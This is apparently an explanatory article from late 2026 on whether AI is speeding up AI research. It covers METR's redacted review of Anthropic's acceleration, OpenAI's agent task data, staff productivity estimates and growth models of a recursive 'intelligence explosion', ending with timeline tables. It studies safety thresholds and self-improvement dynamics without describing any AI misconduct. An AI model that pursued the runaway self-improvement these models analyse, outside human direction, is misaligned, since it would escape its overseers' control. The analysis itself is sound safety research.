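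METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right heavily. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this adds little independent support because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors tend to like fast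 progress.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safer.

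### What caused the speed-up?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, somewhat less than the full doubling.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that the share due to AI has grown since.

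METR is more confident, based on Anthropic's data, that training compute did not cause the faster trend. Compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and the earlier trend includes the benefit of that growth, so compute could explain a faster trend only if it had begun to grow faster.

Other inputs are harder to rule out as causes. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think much of the speed-up probably came from faster growth in inputs such as spending, but that they do not settle how large a part AI played. The effects of spending and AI may partly overlap, because a company that spends more on running AI agents increases both its spending and its use of AI.

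So far, AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers with work they direct. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

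Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so their errors could affect the result. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done, so a company could hand over a quarter of its work to AI without finishing it any sooner.

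### Why does the public trend look steady?

The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This steady rise is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic for several reasons.

Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. METR's figure of 1.9 includes the newest internal models, while Anthropic's figure of 1.7, in its report on Haiku 5.5, excludes them. Unreleased models therefore account for only a small part of the measured acceleration, but they make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump at Mythos Preview.

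A single company's progress can also speed up while the frontier advances at the same pace. In an invented example, the best public score rises by 14 points every year, while a company that starts level with it improves by only 10. After 19 months, the length of METR's baseline period, the company is about 6 points behind. If it catches up over the next year, its score rises by 20 points, twice its old rate, while the best score still rises by 14. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration on public measures was this kind of catching up. METR likewise warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

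The choice of dates also matters. Epoch AI's figure averages the whole period since September 2024, while METR compared the time before October 2025 with the time after it. An average can hide a recent acceleration. If the best public score had risen by 12 points in the first year and 16 in the second, the average would still be 14. The best public score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 173 by late November 2026, or about 18 points a year. That could be the start of an acceleration in public scores, but if each score were off by two points, the rate could be as low as about 15, close to the existing trend.

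Anthropic's index probably includes more internal benchmarks than Epoch AI's, so the same models can improve at different rates on the two. Both indexes depend heavily on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend beyond such tasks to messier work.

AI can make very large gains on a single well-specified task. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. These results don't show that Anthropic's research as a whole sped up by a similar amount, because most of that research has no single number to improve.

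### What Anthropic told the public in August

Three months before METR's assessment, Anthropic described a slower pace in its August 2026 Risk Report, writing that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured further improvement.

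The private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the acceleration factor was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

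A factor of 1.97 is below two, so the public statement was correct on that indicator. But the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and most readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a number further below two.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its assessment and Anthropic's policy, concluding that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

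In May, METR (2026) also found problems in an earlier Anthropic report, the February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how much AI could do on its own. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release.

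McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish, within weeks of METR's assessment, its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

### How well do OpenAI's agents do research?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. In June, the agents had still been doing less work than the humans.

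An update on 18 November showed rapid improvement. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, as shown in the table, which uses figures from OpenAI and the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

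| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Between August and October, agents completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They did best at monitoring and explaining systems and worst at building some systems. Such hard-to-automate work could take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents take over the rest.

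OpenAI warns that the rise in success rates may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. If researchers learned which jobs suit an agent and stopped assigning the others, success rates would rise even if the agents had not improved. Researchers may also give better agents harder problems, which could make success rates understate the improvement.

Agents also work many more hours than they did in spring. By October, each OpenAI researcher was using the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays a day, up from 0.5 in May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest 10% of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

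People still supply most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes interviews with the researchers behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models.

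OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, only 17% faster than Epoch AI's public figure of 14. This is a good reason to doubt that the doubling METR found at Anthropic is happening across the industry, but it is not conclusive. Most of the growth in agents' working time came after May 2026, and research takes months to reach a finished model, so OpenAI's scores may not reflect that growth yet.

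### Does real work lag behind the benchmarks?

Naam bases his case against benchmark trends on the same OpenAI data. He estimates that agents doing actual work inside AI companies succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

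Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real task lengths. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmarks using clear-cut, automatically graded tasks, while real work is messier. METR also timed generally skilled people, who may need up to ten times as long as an expert who already knows the project. That could explain a factor of ten, but would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

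He also argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The next table is a rough check based on OpenAI's success rates. It uses METR's formula for how success falls as tasks get longer, and treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
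|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks, but still fast. The 80% horizon barely changed. Agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable, so Naam's case for slow progress depends largely on requiring 80% success. The 80% estimates are also less certain than the 50% estimates, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data.

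The 80% horizon may be growing slowly partly because of failures unrelated to the model's ability. If one short task in five fails because the request was unclear or a tool broke, improving the model's skill at long tasks won't raise the 80% horizon much. Naam adjusts for this, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

Naam's critique is convincing against anyone who takes a 40-hour time horizon to mean that AI can replace a researcher for a week. But *AI 2027* predicted a gap between benchmarks and real work, as he acknowledges. If progress on real tasks kept doubling every five months, a 33-fold gap would delay a given ability by about two years.

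Naam's argument is much weaker against METR's findings at Anthropic. METR asked how quickly models are improving, and found that AI contributes mainly by assisting people. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher time if its failures are easy to spot. Two thirds of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once, so a failed attempt sets them back less. METR also notes evidence that growth in the AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact, the opposite of what Naam's argument would suggest.

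Naam's criticism of Anthropic's secrecy is better supported. OpenAI and Google have published success rates on real work, while Anthropic removed the strongest evidence for its own acceleration. He calls that irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

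Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji and probably gave the question little thought. Someone who remembers writing a program in an hour instead of a day may also forget the meetings, failed experiments and waiting that filled the rest of the week.

Amdahl's law shows how much the slower parts matter. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

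1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

Even if a researcher really did everything 12 times as fast, the company's models would not improve 12 times as fast. Experiments need chips, and colleagues who also work faster would compete for the same ones. Researchers also tend to try their most promising ideas first, so the extra experiments are likely to be less valuable on average.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter way to interpret such claims. A fourfold gain should mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely, and wrote that believing it would mean expecting advanced AI much sooner.

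Anthropic has also reported that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems. We can infer little about speed from that share. It would be 80% if engineers wrote as much code as before and Claude added four times as much, making total output five times as high. It would also be 80% if Claude replaced four fifths of what engineers used to write, leaving total output unchanged.

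Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each added eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic writes that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's figures are unaudited and were published days after it filed to go public.

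Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase is still informative. He assumed that each line of code is as useful as before and used several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. All of them implied that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He says this is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

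Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every hour of coding needs an hour of other work to be useful. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce at most twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise in code output would mean that the other work has also become faster or less necessary, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. A reply to Kwa on LessWrong describes the last possibility in product development. The writer's team can test more ideas in code because each test takes less effort, but it finds good ideas about as often as before.

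OpenAI's counts have the same weakness. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the company warned such counts are easier to collect than to interpret. More computing power had also become available, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents.

Researchers probably give a more realistic estimate when asked what they would give up to keep their agents, because they have to compare AI with something whose value they know. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff this question. The median respondent would trade 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power to keep frontier coding agents for three months. If 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.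 The question was hypothetical, and few people like to imagine losing colleagues, so the true value could be higher, though it would have to be far higher to come close to 12.

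## Would AI-driven research keep accelerating or settle down?

I. J. Good made the classic case for acceleration in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He thought that once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's argument gives a reason to expect better machines, but not to expect each one to arrive sooner than the last. If every improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before, and makes the machine only 50% better at research, then each improvement takes a third longer than the last.

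The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) that progress would slow down in this way. The number of scientists and the power of their computers had grown exponentially, but he judged that science had advanced at a steady rate. He doubted that physics had progressed more from 1940 to 1990 than from 1890 to 1940.

Chollet explained this with a simulation of an imaginary field containing 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, and researchers take turns choosing the best ones they can make with limited effort. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He concluded that the impact of discoveries shrinks exponentially, so a self-improving AI would stall because each discovery would soon add almost nothing to its abilities. If its computing resources grew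 exponentially, it might progress linearly.

His running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) are much closer to a square-root rule, in which four times the effort brings twice the impact, than to an exponential decline, which would have left the third researcher with about 120 points. Under the square-root rule, if effort grows exponentially, progress does too, at half the rate, until the field begins to run out of discoveries. Chollet had no data for his model and told readers to treat it as something from "a random blog".

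### The steady state

Charles Jones's growth model makes the disagreement precise. With its constant set to 1, it says that

growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is again the level of technology and S is research effort. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress 1.68 times as fast, while doubling the technology cuts the pace to 0.71 of what it was.

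Suppose effort grows at a constant rate n. Growing effort pushes the pace of progress up by λn a year, and harder ideas push it down by β times the growth rate of A. The two cancel when

λn = β × growth rate of A

so A settles at a growth rate of λn/β. If effort grows by 10% a year, technology in this example grows by 15%. Faster progress than that would make ideas harder more quickly than effort could compensate, and growth would fall back.

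A one-off doubling of research effort would raise growth from 15% to about 25%, but growth would then drift back to 15%. The technology would end up about 2.8 times as good as it would otherwise have been. An AI tool that made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving would have the same effect.

### When AI supplies the effort

The result changes if AI does the research. Suppose algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to A, and replacing S with A gives

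growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Economists usually express this as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is how many times the technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. (The exponent r in Toby Ord's equation is a different number, here equal to 1 + λ − β, but it also has its threshold at 1.)

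With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, r is 1.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.25, or 1.19, so the next doubling takes 0.84 times as long. If λ is 0.35, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

| Doubling | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 10.1 | 13.3 |
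| Third | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| Fourth | 7.1 | 16.4 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 18.2 |
| First ten together | 62 (5.2 years) | 200 (16.7 years) |

With r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about six years and three months, so some limit would have to end the acceleration before then. With r = 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never stops.

The square-root rule in Chollet's simulation corresponds to r = 0.5. A self-improving AI would then progress in a straight line without extra resources, until discoveries ran short. That is far from an explosion, but much better than the stall he predicted.

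A high r is not enough to cause an explosion. Bloom and colleagues' figures on research productivity imply an r of about 5 for computer chips and 0.14 for corn seeds. Chip progress still did not become explosive, because better chips never replaced most of the engineers who designed them.

### How large is r for software?

The steady-state formula estimates r as the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

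*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of the think tank GovAI, compares the published estimates. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) tested several statistical methods for estimating such equations, and their figure comes from computer chess. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared the growth in research inputs with how quickly different kinds of software doubled in efficiency. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) studied computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied both computer vision and language models.

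| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values for r are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how much progress would speed up after AI took over all AI research. If r stayed at the level they estimate and there were no other obstacles, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. The paper has more than 20 authors, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

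The data are too weak for much confidence in this. Only the range of r for language models lies entirely above 1, and that range depends on a disputed figure for how fast algorithms improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole training process. If research effort triples every year, r is about 0.4 using the lowest figure and 2.1 using the highest.

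Research effort is just as hard to measure. AI companies hired more people and bought more chips during the same years, and staff numbers don't show how much each contributed. If the extra chips brought much of the progress, dividing progress by staff growth alone overestimates r for a future in which only the number of automated researchers grows. All the estimates also come from periods when people did nearly all the research. Automated researchers might duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would lower λ and therefore r.

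### Experiments need chips and time

A software-driven explosion would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist, because new factories and data centres take years to build. But AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models.

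How much this limits progress depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers and computing power are equally important, both start at 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, then

research effort = 2 / (1/researchers + 1/computing power)

A hundredfold increase in researchers raises effort to 1.98, and no number of them can raise it above 2. With an elasticity of 2, the same increase would raise effort about 30-fold, so a large number of AI researchers would be far more valuable than in the first case, where they would add little.

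Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

Much depends on whether experiments must grow along with the models. Chan and colleagues write that if they must, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in a very large model. Gundlach and colleagues support this concern with their finding that the most valuable algorithmic changes helped mainly at large scale. But researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, and AI might find better ways to do this.

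Training a large model also takes time, currently three months or more. In the example with r = 1.5, the ninth doubling would take three months. If every doubling required a new training run of that length, the acceleration would end there, after almost five years and a 256-fold improvement. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far either approach can go.

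### Work that AI cannot take over

Partial automation can cause a growth spurt that soon ends. In an example based on one by Cunningham and colleagues, training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total needed for training would fall by only half. Some improvements also have a low limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

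Chan and colleagues think automation could still outpace the bottlenecks if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. They cite a model by Davidson and colleagues in which fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the bottlenecks to prevent sustained acceleration. In his March 2026 post *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI models now help to build their successors, but he expects losses at each step and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

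Some of those losses come from organising the work. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. Agents that run on the same model also tend to come up with similar solutions, which means a low λ in the growth equation. People would still decide which projects get scarce computing power, though Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle.

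He also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow, because agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. One of his examples is PostTrainBench, which tests how well AI can improve an existing open model. The best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). This is rapid progress, but on the kind of task Lambert had already said AI would do well.

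An exchange under his earlier post, *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), shows where the two sides differ. Lambert argued that the *AI 2027* scenario was wrong to predict huge speed-ups, because AI research is messy and depends on intuition. A reader replied that the scenario predicts only a fivefold speed-up from AI that can do all the coding, though the reader thought threefold more likely. The scenario's larger speed-ups come later, from AI that is better than people at research as a whole, including the messy parts. The reader guessed that people working without AI help would need three to ten years to get from the first kind of AI to the second.

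Both agree that faster coding alone would not cause an explosion, but they disagree about whether AI will learn good research judgement within a few years. Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence that it is learning. When Anthropic compared decisions in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison covered only single decisions, though, and the value of a whole research direction is harder to check.

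Lambert has partly changed his view. In a September 2026 post quoted in *lessons from nathan lambert*, he expects AI to make designing and testing experiments ten times as fast in the near future, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. If those last two activities take up a fifth of a researcher's time, research as a whole would become about 3.6 times as fast. That would be a very large gain, but progress would settle down again unless AI took over that work too.

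### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research has already become self-sustaining. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up even if the number of researchers, the amount of training compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. It requires

r × (effect of ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on ability) > 1

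They set r to 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To produce the next doubling, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

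The actual effect has probably been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compared this gain with the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. But they also think the effect per point is increasing, so it may be above this average for the latest models.

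Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, below the engineers' estimate of 9%. But if Claude only doubled the engineers' productivity, the effect is about 4% per point, which is below both thresholds.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress faster for as long as outside inputs keep growing. At 9% per point, the left-hand side of the condition is about 0.56. Each doubling of efficiency then supplies a little over half of the growth in effort needed for the next one, and new staff and chips have to supply the rest. Adding this loop to the steady-state formula gives

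growth with the loop = growth without it / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 × growth without it

Algorithmic progress would speed up as AI contributed to the research, then settle at about 2.3 times its old rate. Ability also depends on training compute, which this loop doesn't affect. If algorithms and compute each account for half of the gains, ability would improve about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR's estimates imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. A loop that settles down would be expected to produce a speed-up of about that size, so the estimates are only weak evidence of a loop that keeps accelerating.

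In another loop, better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, and spending does not always lead to new capacity. They cite a report by The Economist that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

An acceleration could also be confined to certain fields. AI that rapidly improves algorithms might get better quickly at software and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, but slowly at work for which good data are scarce. AI research would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy.

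### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible, because no number of first-year students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

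Efficiency alone is not enough, because the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, the most research that even unlimited AI labour can achieve is

research effort with people alone / (1 − α)^2.56

The exponent reflects how well extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. Tadepalli takes its value from an economic model by Epoch AI. If AI can do half the tasks, research effort can rise at most sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

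Better capability alone would not cause an explosion either, because AI that can do more kinds of task still runs on the same chips, so the same amount of AI labour has to cover more work. Only better efficiency increases the supply of AI researchers. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli calculates a separate value of r for each.

He measures efficiency growth by combining four estimates of how quickly AI gets cheaper at a fixed level of performance, which together imply about a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Staff numbers at AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so their ratio, r, is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, which is only just enough to produce the next doubling.

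The capability calculation starts from METR's time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better software accounts for 46% of that growth and more compute for the rest. He then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to work out how much research a longer horizon would automate. On this basis, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting r is 3.45, far above the threshold.

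The 60% figure is probably too high for real research, because few of METR's tasks are long and real projects can take months. Tadepalli allows for a much lower value, but r for capability is still about 1.4 at the bottom of his range if the other inputs are unchanged.

He then ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of progress fast enough | 49% |
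| Only capability fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency fast enough | 7% |
| Neither fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. In the model, AI also never does every task, and AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as a gain in efficiency. The last two simplifications could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

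A more reliable result is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it had the lower r in 80% of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

### What has changed in the inputs?

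Time horizons have recently doubled faster than Tadepalli assumed. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months would raise his r for capability from 3.45 to about 4.1. This would barely change his conclusion, because capability was already growing fast enough in most of the runs.

Research effort has changed much more. Both calculations use staff growth from before AI agents did much of the work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Its researchers' use of agents also grew more than tenfold between May and October. Dividing this year's progress by this year's growth in staff would leave out most of that extra effort and make r too high.

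The surge in computing for agents also weakens one of Lambert's arguments from 2025. He doubted that companies would let AI researchers decide on their own how to use billions of dollars' worth of computing power. People still direct the work, but OpenAI clearly considers agents worth a rapidly growing share of its chips.

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers have also changed. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain at about 12-fold. A gain of that size would be just enough to reach the 15% threshold if it were spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. But the staff were rating a newer and better model, so the gain per point was smaller. METR also treated the polls as very weak evidence.

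Efficiency growth matters more than any other input in Tadepalli's model, and it is also one of the least certain. He estimates it mainly from the falling price of running open models on a test of graduate-level science questions. Those data cover only April 2024 to November 2025 and give a range of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Most of the growth in the use of agents came after that period. If agents have since sped up the search for more efficient methods, his estimate would not reflect it.

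## What does each view imply for AI timelines?

Steady progress could bring very capable AI almost as soon as accelerating progress would. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, AI will be able to do a year's worth of some kinds of work by mid-2028. If progress slows, that milestone could come in 2030 or later, and if it levels off, AI might never reach it. The forecast date can depend as much on which milestone is used as on whether progress accelerates, stays steady or slows.

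### From doubling times to dates

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings from 16 hours to a working year is

log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7

The table shows how long those seven doublings take on five paths. It also gives dates for a working month of 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away.

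| Time per doubling | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 20 months (November 2027) |
| 4 months, then 10% less each time | 12 months (March 2027) | 21 months (December 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 28 months (July 2028) |
| 4 months, then 20% more each time | 17 months (August 2027) | 52 months (July 2030) |
| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

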